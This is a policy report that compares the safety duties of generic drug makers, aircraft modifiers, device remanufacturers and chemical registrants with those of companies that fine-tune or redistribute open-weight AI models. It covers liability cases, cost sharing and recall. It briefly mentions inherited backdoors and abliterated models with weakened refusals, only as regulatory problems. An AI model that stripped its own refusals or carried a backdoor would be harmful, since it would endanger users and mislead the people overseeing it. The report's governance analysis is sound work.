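The system is slower when a generic maker is the first to notice a problem. Medicines for Europe's *Signal detection and related safety label updates for generics in the EU* (2026), a position paper from the generic industry's association, describes a case involving a common group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. Between 2020 and 2022, several generic makers applied to add a warning that taking the drugs from the 20th week of pregnancy could leave too little fluid around the fetus, based on published cases and knowledge of how the drugs work. Many national regulators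 rejected the applications, mainly because the reference product's label did not yet carry the warning and no EU-wide review was under way. Others asked for new wording. The label text became consistent only after nearly two years, when the EU's regulators carried out a coordinated review.

Generic makers have no clinical trials of their own and often can't supply the product-specific evidence that regulators want. The association proposes letting them send a short notice of a suspected risk to the European Medicines Agency, which would gather data from all the makers and tell them the outcome at the same time. It also wants one common EU label for each generic medicine. Both changes would save its members money, but the painkiller case supports its point that a small company may notice a risk without being able to prove it. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model would often be in the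 same position.

### Joint studies, fees and the new EU law

Reports sometimes raise a question that only a new study can answer. If the same concern affects several companies' products, EU regulators encourage the companies to run one joint study instead of several small ones. In the United States, the FDA can order makers of brand-name drugs and biologics, including biosimilars, to run safety studies after approval, but it cannot order generic makers to do so. In 2013, the FDA ordered studies of long-acting opioid painkillers, and the companies formed a consortium to run them.

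Companies pay for much of the EU's shared safety monitoring. The European Medicines Agency charges a fee for each joint assessment and divides it among the companies that had to submit reports, in proportion to the number of product registrations each holds. If the fee were €20,000 and three companies held 60, 30 and 10 registrations, they would pay €12,000, €6,000 and €2,000. Companies with nationally approved products also pay an annual fee towards safety monitoring, so many generic makers that write no periodic reports still contribute. Companies can't avoid these charges by letting a competitor go first, so they have much less incentive to free ride. This works because every product has a registered owner whom the agency can bill.

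The EU has just replaced the legislation behind this system. RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) reports that the new law enters into force on 23 December 2026. National Law Review's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026) expects most of it to apply from late 2028, so generic makers should keep their exemption from periodic reports at least until then. The main changes concern the supply of medicines and the period before competitors can enter the market. The standard period of market protection falls from two years to one, although companies can earn that year back, for example by treating an unmet medical need. Some drugs may therefore go from one maker to many a year sooner.

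### Biosimilars and the problem of near-copies

A conventional drug usually contains 20 to 100 atoms, and a laboratory can show that two versions are chemically identical. Biologics are much larger, and small differences in manufacturing can change them. In the United States, a biosimilar's maker must show that its product is "highly similar" to the original, with no clinically meaningful difference. As Chao and colleagues point out, two biosimilars of the same original don't have to be similar to each other. Each may also change as its maker alters the manufacturing process.

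The best-known warning about such changes involved an original biologic, not a copy. Between 1998 and 2004, a growing number of European patients taking anaemia drugs developed antibodies that stopped them from making red blood cells. *Biosimilars 101*, a guide for American cancer doctors, explains that investigators traced the problem to a manufacturing change in one product, Eprex. It took a long time to identify Eprex, even though only three drugs of this type were on the market. The European market now has many more, including one biosimilar that companies sell under three brand names.

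Since 2017 the FDA has added a suffix of four meaningless lowercase letters to the name of each new biologic. The first American biosimilar of Humira, whose active ingredient is adalimumab, is called adalimumab-atto. The first part identifies the family and the suffix identifies the product. Under a similar scheme for AI, the name of Cursor's Composer 2 would have begun with Kimi K2.5.

According to The Center for Biosimilars' *FDA releases guidance on biologic biosimilar and interchangeable biosimilar naming conventions*, the FDA decided in a draft update not to add suffixes to biologics it had already approved, so Humira's ingredient is still named adalimumab, with no suffix. A safety report that uses the plain name could concern Humira or a biosimilar whose suffix the reporter left out.

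The EU doesn't use suffixes, but its rules require reports about biologics to include the brand name and batch number. *Comparative Safety Profiles of Biosimilars vs. Originators Used in Rheumatology* could therefore compare reports on 19 biosimilars with reports on the four original medicines, brand by brand. A batch number can also reveal a fault in a single production run.

But people often leave out batch numbers. *EU pharmacovigilance regulatory requirements of anticancer biosimilar monoclonal antibodies* notes that European medical staff record them poorly, and the American record is no better. GaBI Online's *AE reporting for biologicals* describes a study of 4,703 FAERS reports on insulin, of which only 37 per cent gave a lot number. In 16 per cent, the name was too vague to identify the manufacturer, and 87 per cent of those reports also lacked a lot number, so investigators could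 not trace about one insulin report in seven.

Legal categories create another gap. *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* describes chemically made copies of biologics, which the EU's special tracing rules don't cover because the copies are not biologics. Welding sells its version of the bone drug teriparatide through 11 separate approval procedures, each with a different brand name.

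Tracing will probably matter more in the next few years, because regulators are asking biosimilar makers for less evidence before approval. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping many of the trials that compare a biosimilar's effectiveness with the original's, which take one to three years and cost about $24 million. Goodwin Procter's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency also proposed cutting some studies of how the body absorbs and removes the drug. Mondaq's *FDA Releases Congressional Justification For FY 2027 Budget* reports that the FDA has asked Congress to treat every approved biosimilar as interchangeable with its original. Interchangeable status can let pharmacists substitute one product for the other, so doctors would more often be unsure which one a patient had received. The FDA argues that these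 changes would lower costs and that current science no longer justifies the extra tests.

### Public surveillance and who should pay for it

A regulator can also search for harm without waiting for anyone to report it. The FDA does this with Sentinel, a network of health insurers and other organisations that hold medical records. These organisations keep the records on their own computers. The FDA sends them a program that counts, for example, how many people had a stroke within 30 days of starting a drug, and they run it and return the totals. Because the records show how many people received each product, the FDA can calculate rates of harm, which it can't do with FAERS.

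The FDA and researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital developed a Sentinel tool that tracks how many patients use each manufacturer's version of a drug and how often they switch between versions. It could show, for example, that patients were switching away from one company's generic unusually fast. But Sentinel works best for harms that lead to a diagnosis or a bill, and someone usually has to suspect a harm before searching for it. AI hosts could answer a regulator's questions about misuse in a similar way, without handing over their users' conversations.

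Under Kesselheim, Avorn and Greene's proposal, as GaBI Online describes it, a very small fee on each generic prescription would pay for pooled monitoring. The FDA or another public body would collect the reports, commission further research where necessary, and add new findings to a single agreed label for all manufacturers. The proposal would also provide public money for research on old drugs. Manufacturers now often fund this research themselves and have reasons not to pursue it.

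If pharmacies filled four billion generic prescriptions a year, a one-cent fee on each would raise $40 million. Each company would contribute according to its sales, and none could gain an advantage by refusing to pay. The fee would also discourage competition less than requiring each company to run its own large studies. Hemel and Ouellette argue that policies to improve the quality of off-patent drugs tend to raise prices or cause shortages, because demanding requirements keep some manufacturers out of the market. Their argument concerns approval and manufacturing standards, but expensive monitoring duties would probably affect small firms similarly.

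Congress has not introduced the prescription fee. Since 2012, generic makers have instead paid the FDA user fees, mainly to speed up the review of new applications, and the agency may spend part of the money on safety work after approval. A government could charge for monitoring AI models by collecting a similar fee from companies that sell access to them, but there would be no sale to charge when someone downloads the weights for free.

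## Who must warn and who must pay when a copied medicine causes harm?

American generic makers must report the harm their drugs do, but they can't add a warning to their own labels. The company that holds the approval for the original drug normally controls the wording for every copy. This keeps labels consistent but has left many injured patients with nobody to sue.

### Why a copy carries the brand's warnings

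A drug's label includes the prescribing information for doctors and the text on the package. The 1984 law that created the short approval route for generics requires a copy's label to match the brand's. The FDA's *Generic Drugs* page lists a few permitted differences, such as the manufacturer's name, the package size and the omission of uses that a patent still protects. When the brand's label changes, generic makers must promptly update theirs.

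Brand makers usually need the FDA's approval to change a label, but under a rule called "changes being effected" they can strengthen a warning immediately while applying for approval. A generic maker may use this rule only to match a change in the brand's label or to follow the FDA's instructions. If it discovers a new danger, it can send its evidence to the FDA and ask for a new label for both the brand and generic versions.

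State law mostly determines whether a company must compensate an injured patient, and it requires manufacturers to warn about dangers they know of or should know of. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, which is called pre-emption. In three cases, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a drug company could have obeyed both state and federal law.

### Three cases at the Supreme Court

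In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Diana Levine, a professional musician. A clinic injected Phenergan, Wyeth's brand of the anti-nausea drug promethazine, directly into her vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned about injection into an artery but did not specifically warn against injecting the drug straight into a vein, although using a drip would have removed nearly all of the risk. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

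Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". At least 20 patients had suffered similar amputations before Levine, and Wyeth could have reanalysed those cases and strengthened its warning under the "changes being effected" rule. Wyeth had no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. The Court also noted that Congress had known about state drug lawsuits for 70 years without barring them.

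The U.S. Supreme Court decided *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011) on the ground that generic makers cannot strengthen a warning on their own. Doctors had prescribed Reglan, a brand of the digestive drug metoclopramide, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy. Pharmacists gave both women a generic, and after taking it for several years both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. Studies the Court cited found the disorder in up to 29 per cent of patients who took the drug for several years. Since 1985 the label had mentioned the disorder and said that treatment beyond 12 weeks "cannot be recommended". The FDA did not order a boxed warning until 2009.

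The women argued that the generic makers could have used the "changes being effected" rule or written to doctors. The FDA told the Court that neither was allowed. It said a letter would count as labelling, and if only the generic makers sent one, doctors might wrongly think the generics differed from the brand. The agency believed the companies should have asked it to strengthen the label for everyone, but the companies denied having that duty.

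By five votes to four, the Court held that the women could not sue even if the duty existed. The majority asked whether a company could independently do what state law required. State law required a stronger label, and asking the FDA for one would not have met that requirement. The majority reasoned that if the mere chance of persuading the agency were enough, a company could also be expected to persuade Congress to change the law, and federal and state law would almost never conflict.

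Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, would have required the companies to show that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. She pointed out that a brand maker also eventually needs the FDA to agree to a change. Under her approach, a generic maker would have had a defence if the FDA had rejected its request or had not yet answered when the patient was injured, which would have given companies a reason to ask for stronger warnings. Under the majority's rule, a company that notices a danger and says nothing has the same defence against these lawsuits as one that asks repeatedly.

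Suppose a doctor prescribes Reglan to two patients. One pharmacist supplies the brand and another a generic, as state law allows. Both patients take the same ingredient with the same label and develop the same disorder. The patient who took the brand can sue its maker for failing to warn her, but the other can't sue the generic's maker. The majority admitted that from Mensing's and Demahy's perspective this "makes little sense" and said that Congress or the FDA could change the rules. Patients often can't avoid the problem by asking for the brand, because their insurer may not pay for it.

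In *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2013, the patient challenged the drug's design instead. Karen Bartlett took a generic version of the painkiller sulindac for shoulder pain and developed a rare reaction that destroyed more than 60 per cent of her skin or turned it into open wounds. She spent months in a coma and is nearly blind. The trial judge dismissed her claim about the warning because her doctor admitted he had not read it. But the jury decided that the drug was unreasonably dangerous and awarded her more than $21 million.

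The Court overturned the award, again by five votes to four. Under New Hampshire law, a product's safety depended on its danger weighed against its usefulness and the quality of its warning. Mutual could not lawfully change the ingredient, and a single-molecule drug can't be redesigned anyway, so only a better warning could have made it safer. *Mensing* had already established that a generic maker couldn't provide one. A lower court had suggested that Mutual could have obeyed both laws by not selling sulindac. The majority replied that companies could avoid almost any legal conflict by leaving the market, so accepting this argument would make pre-emption meaningless. It left open whether patients could sue over significant new evidence that the FDA had never seen, since federal law might then forbid the sale itself.

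### How often new dangers appear after generics arrive

The consumer group Public Citizen later gathered evidence against an FDA statement, cited by the majority in *Mensing*, that genuinely new information about long-used drugs "appears infrequently". *Testimony of Allison M. Zieve* (Zieve, 2014), given to a House subcommittee, reports that the group found 53 drugs that had received a boxed warning after generics entered the market. The group had searched only a five-year period and thought the list was probably incomplete. Zieve also cited an article by three FDA staff members and two academics, which found that boxed warnings came a median of 10 years after approval, and new contraindications, which tell doctors when not to use a drug, a median of 13 years after.

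The count of 53 shows that serious warnings often come late, but it doesn't show how many would have come sooner if generic makers had been able to add them. Manufacturers initiated 58 per cent of safety-related label changes in 2010, but the FDA initiated 84 per cent of the boxed warnings. This could mean that companies matter less for the most serious warnings, or that the FDA had to act because companies hadn't. Public Citizen also had a stake in the argument, because it had petitioned the FDA in 2011 to let generic makers update their labels.

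Brand makers lose their market quickly. Public Citizen's petition reported that in 2010 generics took more than 80 per cent of a drug's market within six months of patent expiry, up from 55 per cent in 2006. Many brands then disappear. According to a 2012 study by the generic industry's association, 45 per cent of generics on sale, about 2,000 products, had no brand-name equivalent on the market. As Sotomayor warned in *Mensing*, patients who take those drugs have no manufacturer they can sue for an inadequate warning.

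Zieve's main example was the acne drug Accutane, which the FDA approved in 1982. A generic followed in 2002. Reports linked the drug to inflammatory bowel disease throughout that time, but according to Zieve the label carried no warning until the FDA ordered one in 2009. Patients who had taken the generic could not recover their medical costs from the manufacturers. The brand's maker could have added the warning at any time, so being allowed to warn did not ensure that it would.

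### The 2013 proposal and the 2020 law

In November 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen their own warnings immediately, as brand makers can. The agency would have invited the brand's maker to submit a matching revision so it could review both together. Once the FDA approved a change, the other makers would have had 30 days to adopt it.

Critics feared that doctors and patients would see different warnings on equivalent drugs and lose confidence in generics. Zieve replied that any difference would be brief, and that a 2012 study had already found frequent inconsistencies between brand and generic labels. Critics also expected companies to warn about too much to protect themselves. A senior FDA official had said the agency rarely saw this, but its experience was with brand makers, which can lose sales if a label frightens doctors. A generic maker risks losing fewer sales,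 because pharmacists usually choose which generic to supply and doctors rarely compare the labels.

The industry's main objection was cost. Companies that could change their labels could also be sued for failing to, and the industry predicted that this would raise prices and lead some firms and insurers to withdraw. Zieve pointed out that generic makers had faced such lawsuits until 2011 while their industry grew rapidly, and that prices per prescription had not fallen after *Mensing*. Three years of prices are weak evidence, since many other things affect them. Her stronger point was that protecting companies from lawsuits shifts the cost of injuries to patients, health insurers and taxpayers.

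The FDA dropped the proposal in 2018. BioWorld's *US FDA proposes updates to 21-year-old ANDA labeling guidance* reports that the agency promised a more active role in updating labels and, more than three years later, issued draft guidance to help generic makers keep their labels in line with the brand's. Other FDA draft guidance covers generics whose reference product has lost its approval for reasons other than safety or effectiveness.

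In 2020, Congress addressed part of the problem with a law that lets the FDA update the labels of generics whose reference product is no longer approved. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, applies only if the reference product did not lose approval for safety or effectiveness reasons and no patent or exclusive rights remain. The agency notifies every company with an approved generic, and each has 30 days to agree or explain its objections. After discussion, the FDA can order the change. A company must then correct its electronic label within 30 days and its paper label at the next printing, or its product becomes illegal to sell.

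The law doesn't apply when a brand maker stops selling a drug but keeps its approval. It also bars the FDA from choosing a drug for an update solely because of new safety information, though the agency can consider such information once it has chosen the drug for another reason. Since 2007 the FDA has had a separate power to order label changes in response to new safety information, and if the brand is no longer on sale it can direct the order to generic makers. Lachman Consultants' *Revised Draft Guidance on Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) describes the agency's latest draft on who must make these changes and when. Neither the law nor the FDA's power to order changes lets a generic maker act alone, so the reasoning in *Mensing* presumably still protects it from lawsuits.

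### Should the brand's maker pay for harm from a copy?

Some patients who took generics have sued the brand's maker instead, arguing that it is responsible because it wrote the warning. Lawyers call this theory innovator liability. In Conte v. Wyeth (2008), a California appeals court let a woman who had taken only generic metoclopramide sue Wyeth for negligence. The court reasoned that Wyeth could foresee that doctors would rely on its information and pharmacists would then supply a generic.

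California's Supreme Court went further in T.H. v. Novartis (2017). A pregnant woman had taken generic terbutaline, an asthma drug that doctors also used to delay early labour, and her twins later had developmental problems. Novartis had sold the brand to another company about six years before she took the drug. The court ruled that the family could sue Novartis over a warning that was already inadequate when Novartis controlled the label. *Hatch-Waxman and Defective Generic Drug Labels*, a Yale Journal on Regulation article on who should pay for such injuries, notes that the court used an ordinary duty-of-care analysis.

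Massachusetts took a middle position in Rafferty v. Merck (2018), a case about generic finasteride, which treats an enlarged prostate. Its highest court rejected claims of ordinary negligence against a brand maker but allowed claims that the maker recklessly disregarded an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. All three rulings let a case continue without deciding whether the company had done anything wrong.

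Most states don't accept innovator liability. A federal appeals court rejected it in 1994, in Foster v. American Home Products, partly because it believed generic makers could strengthen their own warnings. *Mensing* later removed that premise, but most courts still held that a manufacturer answers only for its own products. Iowa's Supreme Court did so in 2014 and West Virginia's in 2018. Alabama's accepted innovator liability in 2014, but the legislature reversed the decision the next year.

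The argument for holding the brand's maker responsible is that it designed the original research, wrote the warning and knew that generics would have to copy it. A company that expects to pay for all the harm from a bad warning also has more reason to look for dangers while it is the only one selling the drug.

The main objection is that the brand's maker would have to insure its competitors' customers. Suppose a drug sells 10 million prescriptions before generics arrive and 90 million afterwards, all of them generic, and that a missing warning causes an average of $1 of harm per prescription. If each company pays for harm from its own products, the brand's maker owes $10 million, or $1 for each prescription it sells. If it also pays for harm from the copies, it owes $100 million, or $10 for each. Companies might raise the prices of new drugs to cover this liability, but a company whose patent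 expired before a court changed the rules could not raise its earlier prices.

The Yale Journal on Regulation analysis considers other ways to compensate injured patients. Congress could let patients sue generic makers under strict liability, which would make companies pay for harm from defective warnings even when they had no power to correct them. In the 1970s, a federal court in California applied similar reasoning to a railway after munitions it was legally obliged to carry exploded. Taxpayers could instead fund compensation as part of the cost of cheap medicines. Brand and generic makers could also pay into a joint fund, since the brand maker largely determines the warning and the generic makers sell the product. A joint fund seems the fairest option, but deciding each company's share would be difficult.

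### Does the comparison with medicines hold for AI models?

Generics law depends on the copy being the same as the original, but even a generic medicine can differ from its brand. Public Citizen's petition cited the antidepressant Budeprion XL, a generic of Wellbutrin XL, as having side effects not associated with the brand. Modified AI models differ from the original on purpose, and they inherit its abilities more reliably than its refusals. The case for making an original developer pay is therefore strongest for unmodified copies and inherited faults, such as a backdoor in the original weights, and weak for faults that a modifier introduced.

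Drug regulators also know who makes each approved generic, though patients may not know whose pills they took. Courts faced an extreme version of this problem with DES, a drug given to pregnant women that harmed some of their daughters decades later. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed victims to collect from manufacturers according to their market shares. That works only if the companies are known and someone can estimate their sales. In Case B, a firm sells a product built on open weights, so an injured customer usually has someone to sue. Under the EU's new liability rules, that firm can be liable for faults that came with the original model. In Case C, the uploader is anonymous, so a person who downloaded the model directly may have no one to sue.

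Counting users matters for the same reason. Prescription records from pharmacies could be used to divide a compensation bill. AI developers and hosts in Cases A and B can count requests, so a joint fund could charge them in proportion to use. Download counts would be a poor substitute in Case C, and private use in Case D leaves no public count. A developer that gives its weights away also has no period of high prices in which to raise money for later injuries, unless it earns revenue from the model in another way.

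The comparison with generic drugs fails most clearly on control of the warning. Generic makers escaped lawsuits because federal law stopped them from changing either the drug or its label. No such rule stops modifiers from rewriting the model card, adding filters or retraining the model, so the reasoning in *Mensing* and *Bartlett* gives them no defence. Innovator liability would also transfer poorly, because it relies on the brand maker's control over the copy's warning, and the original developer can't edit a stranger's model card. The narrower idea in *Conte*, that a company answers for information on which others foreseeably rely, fits better, since a developer that publishes misleading safety results can foresee that modifiers will use them. The threshold in *Rafferty* would limit the developer's liability to cases of recklessness.

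Warnings spread well once a brand-name drug's label changes, because every generic maker must update its label to match. Developers who modify AI models have no general duty to follow updates to the original model's documentation or pass them on. An AI law could create that duty, but it should not require all documentation to match, because modifiers need to report faults that only their own versions have. If a federal law did require identical wording for a whole model family, modifiers might gain the same protection from state lawsuits that generic makers have.

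Recall works much better for medicines than for open-weight models. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, pharmacies can stop supplying it, and patients who already have it eventually run out. Downloaded weights don't run out, although hosts can stop serving a dangerous model, which would protect many of the customers in Case B. Testing before release and warnings that reach existing users therefore matter more for open-weight models than for medicines.

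The 2020 law is a useful precedent for models that their developers have abandoned, because it lets the FDA update a drug's warning after the original company has gone. The FDA notifies a known list of generic makers. A model hub could similarly notify modifiers that declared the abandoned model as their base, though it would miss those that hid the connection or kept their derivatives private. An AI version should allow new safety information alone to justify choosing a model for an update, which the 2020 law does not allow for drugs.

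## How do other industries divide safety duties when someone else modifies a product?

Generic drugs are a limited comparison for fine-tuned models because a generic drug maker tries to reproduce the original product, not change it. Aviation and medical device regulators regularly deal with deliberate changes to products. Chemicals law can make companies that enter the market later pay for safety evidence, and the European Union's new software rules require companies to pass information back to the makers of components they use.

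### Aircraft modifications

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets the safety rules. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, anyone who makes a major change to another company's certified design must apply for a supplemental type certificate. The supplemental certificate consists of the original certificate and the FAA's approval of the change. If the change is extensive enough, the design needs a new type certificate.

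The applicant must show that the altered aircraft meets the safety requirements, which means testing both the new part and the areas the change affects. A company that fits longer wingtips, for example, has to examine the wing that carries them. It can rely on the original certification for areas the change does not affect.

A significant change to an aircraft's design must generally meet the latest safety standards, not the ones that applied when the aircraft was first certified. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the FAA judges significance in the context of all earlier relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. By contrast, the EU's one-third rule for AI models doesn't clearly take earlier modifications into account.

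Minor changes are those with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. A company can have them approved, using a method the FAA accepts, before it sends the agency any supporting data. The classification depends on a change's effect, so a cheap alteration can be major and an expensive new cabin interior can be minor.

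Under section 21.3 of the FAA's rules, each holder of an original or supplemental certificate must report failures in what it made (ARSA, 2023). Reportable failures include the complete loss of more than one electrical or hydraulic system (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Holders must report within 24 hours of determining that such a failure occurred, unless improper maintenance caused it or someone else has already reported it to the FAA. According to the FAA's *Continued Operational Safety*, they must also give owners instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy.

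### The Tamarack winglets

Tamarack Aerospace Group, in Idaho, makes winglets for small Cessna Citation jets. Winglets are upturned wingtips that save fuel but increase the load on the wing. Tamarack's version has small control surfaces that move automatically to offset the extra load, so owners can fit the winglets without strengthening the wing.

In 2018 a Citation with these winglets crashed on a flight from Indiana to Chicago. By May 2019, regulators had also received five reports of modified aircraft rolling without pilot command, though all five landed safely. Cranfield Aerospace Solutions, which held the supplemental certificate at the time, told owners to switch the system off and tape the control surfaces in place. European regulators allowed up to 100 hours of flying this way. The FAA found that nobody had tested the tape well enough, and its *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation,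 Inc. Airplanes* (2019) banned the aircraft from flying until the agency had approved a modification.

The order covered an estimated 76 aircraft registered in the United States. *NTSB reverses findings that pinned fatal accident on Tamarack winglets*, from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, puts the number grounded at 91. Tamarack filed for bankruptcy protection soon afterwards and emerged in 2021. The FAA replaced the grounding order in November 2020 with *Airworthiness Directives; Textron Aviation, Inc* (2020).

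The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in 2021 that the winglet system had caused the crash. Tamarack disputed this, and the board withdrew the finding in February 2024. *NTSB Retracts Tamarack Winglet Blame in Fatal Citation 525 Crash* (Walsh) reports that the board now attributes the crash to the pilot's inability to regain control after a roll that began for unknown reasons. The FAA had good reason to act before the investigation ended, but doing so was very expensive for a small company whose product may not have been at fault. AI regulators would also have to decide whether to act before the cause was known if several incidents seemed to involve one derivative.

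Tamarack later found a different fault through its own reliability programme. If either of two small electronic parts failed, the system could stop working without warning the crew, who might then fly the aircraft beyond the wing's limits. Tamarack reported this under section 21.3, although the failure had not occurred on any aircraft. The FAA responded in the Federal Register (2024) with an order requiring new markings on the left wing's control surface and a check before each flight. The order applied to 148 American aircraft and cost about $147.50 per aircraft. The FAA could limit it to Citations with these winglets because every installation had used the same certificate.

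In Case B, where a firm sells a product built on open weights, a similar rule would require the firm to show that its whole model was still safe and to report its own failures. The anonymous uploader in Case C would not need a certificate unless hubs refused uncertified models. The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can usually tell which parts of an aircraft a winglet affects, while fine-tuning can change every weight. Regulators also have no agreed standard for language models comparable to airworthiness.

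### When repairing a medical device becomes making a new one

Hospitals often pay independent companies to maintain infusion pumps, scanners and other equipment. American law treats a company that restores a device to its original condition very differently from one that changes it. FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024), a non-binding guide, defines servicing as returning a device to the safety and performance specifications set by its manufacturer. Remanufacturing significantly changes those specifications or the device's intended use, even if the change is an improvement. The FDA looks at what a company does to a particular device, whatever the company calls itself.

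A change is generally significant if it takes the device outside its original specifications, introduces a new risk or significantly alters an existing one. Companies should assess each change separately, then the combined effect of all the changes. In one of the FDA's examples, a repairer replaces an infusion pump's bent door with another company's door, which has the same dimensions but is more rigid, and confirms that the pump still delivers fluid at the right rate. This counts as servicing, whereas removing or bypassing a safety feature, such as an alarm, is probably remanufacturing.

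The FDA is stricter about software. It considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing because they affect the software's architecture, requirements and other key characteristics. It doesn't recommend the risk assessment it uses for physical parts, because traditional statistical methods can't determine the probability that software will fail. Instead, it lists activities that are probably not remanufacturing, such as installing the manufacturer's own updates, restoring an earlier configuration, checking for viruses and making backups. A company that makes some other change and believes it is insignificant should record why.

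A remanufacturer has the same general duties as the original manufacturer. It must register with the FDA, list its devices and run a quality system. If the type of device requires FDA authorisation before sale, the remanufacturer needs its own. When it learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it must report this, normally within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. The remanufactured device may need new warnings, and it needs a new identifier so that a hospital's report can name the company that changed it.

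Companies that only service devices have much lighter duties. The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against independent servicers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024), a law firm's summary. This gives companies a reason to describe their work as servicing. In a 2018 report to Congress, the FDA found that most of the complaints and incident reports it had received about inadequate servicing actually concerned remanufacturing.

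Some companies also go from servicing a device to remanufacturing it by accident, because they lack the instructions to restore it properly. The FDA therefore encourages manufacturers to publish key specifications, maintenance schedules, test procedures and warnings. Original AI developers could similarly publish refusal rates and the tests that produced them, so that modifiers could check whether their versions still met those rates.

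Under this approach, a firm in Case B that weakened a model's refusals would take on a manufacturer's duties even if the change used almost no compute. So would the uploader of an abliterated model in Case C, though the FDA's tools work against companies it can find and inspect. The comparison is also imperfect because a general-purpose model usually lacks the defined purpose and approved specifications that a device has. Regulators would therefore have to decide which of the model's properties a modifier must preserve.

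### Making latecomers pay for safety tests in the EU

Aviation and device regulators require whoever modifies a product to produce evidence, but they don't solve the free-rider problem, in which one company pays for evidence that others use. Chemicals law solves it by making payment a condition of selling the product.

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Those handling larger quantities must provide more safety information. Before registering, a newcomer must ask the agency whether anyone has already registered the substance. If it has already been tested on vertebrate animals, the newcomer must use those results and share the cost of the tests, because repeating them would kill animals without producing new information.

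Under Articles 27 and 30 of REACH, the companies must divide the costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way". Each pays only for information that it needs for its own registration. If they can't agree on a formula, they pay equal shares. A 2016 implementing regulation also requires them to itemise the costs and plan for refunds when more companies join.

Suppose the first company spends €600,000 on tests that every registrant needs and €300,000 on further tests that only its own large volume requires. Two small importers join later, and all three use equal shares. Each company's total cost after refunds would be:

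| | First company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company alone | €900,000 | – | – |
| After the second joins | €600,000 | €300,000 | – |
| After the third joins | €500,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |

The third company pays the first two €100,000 each, or €200,000 in total. Neither importer pays for the further tests. Twelve years after a company submits a study summary, other registrants can use it for free.

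Equal shares can seem unfair to small companies. An importer of two tonnes a year could pay as much as a producer of nine tonnes, because both need the same basic information. Newcomers also object to administrative charges that they can't check, which is why the 2016 regulation requires itemised costs. If negotiations fail, the European Chemicals Agency examines whether each side made every effort to agree. It can let the newcomer use the existing data, but it doesn't set the price, so the companies may end up in a national court.

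### Pesticide data and arbitration in the United States

The main American pesticide law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), has a similar system but no formula. A company that registers a new active ingredient normally has exclusive use of its safety data for 10 years. After that, until 15 years after the company submitted a study, the Environmental Protection Agency can use that study to approve a competitor's product if the competitor has offered to pay. If the two companies don't agree on a price within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. A competitor that refuses to take part can lose its registration.

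Because the Act doesn't say how to calculate the payment, the choice of method can matter more than the cost of the tests. Suppose the tests cost $12 million and the latecomer is the third seller, with 10 per cent of the market. It would pay $4 million if the companies split the cost equally, or $1.2 million if they split it by sales. The first company may also want compensation for the risk it took and the time its data saved a competitor. In a 1983 arbitration between two chemical companies, Stauffer and PPG, the panel awarded Stauffer half of its testing costs and a royalty on PPG's sales until 1992. Other companies challenged the system as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld the use of binding arbitration in Thomas v. Union Carbide (1985).

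FIFRA also covers safety questions that arise after approval, which makes it a better model for monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency can demand new data from every company with a registered product containing the same ingredient. Each company must show within 90 days that it is taking steps to provide the data, and the companies may agree to share the cost of a single study. If a company neither produces the data nor helps pay for it, the agency can move to suspend its registration. In the earlier example of 20 firms and a $10 million monitoring programme, a similar threat would remove the advantage of not contributing.

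For Case B, a regulator could require every firm that sells a derivative of a model to help pay for tests of inherited abilities and backdoors. Under REACH's principle, a firm would not have to pay for tests that don't apply to its version. Case C is much harder because an anonymous uploader has no registration to suspend and no sales on which to base a share. Chemical companies can also rely on one another's data because they sell the same substance, whereas a shared test of a model's refusals would provide little information about a derivative.

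### The Cyber Resilience Act

Software often includes components that other people wrote, many of them volunteers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026.

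Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a single portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, where manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Each report goes to a national response team, which forwards it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. According to the European Commission, a team can delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances if there are good security reasons.

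Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix being ready. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that manufacturers must also tell affected users, and that the reporting duty covers products already on the market.

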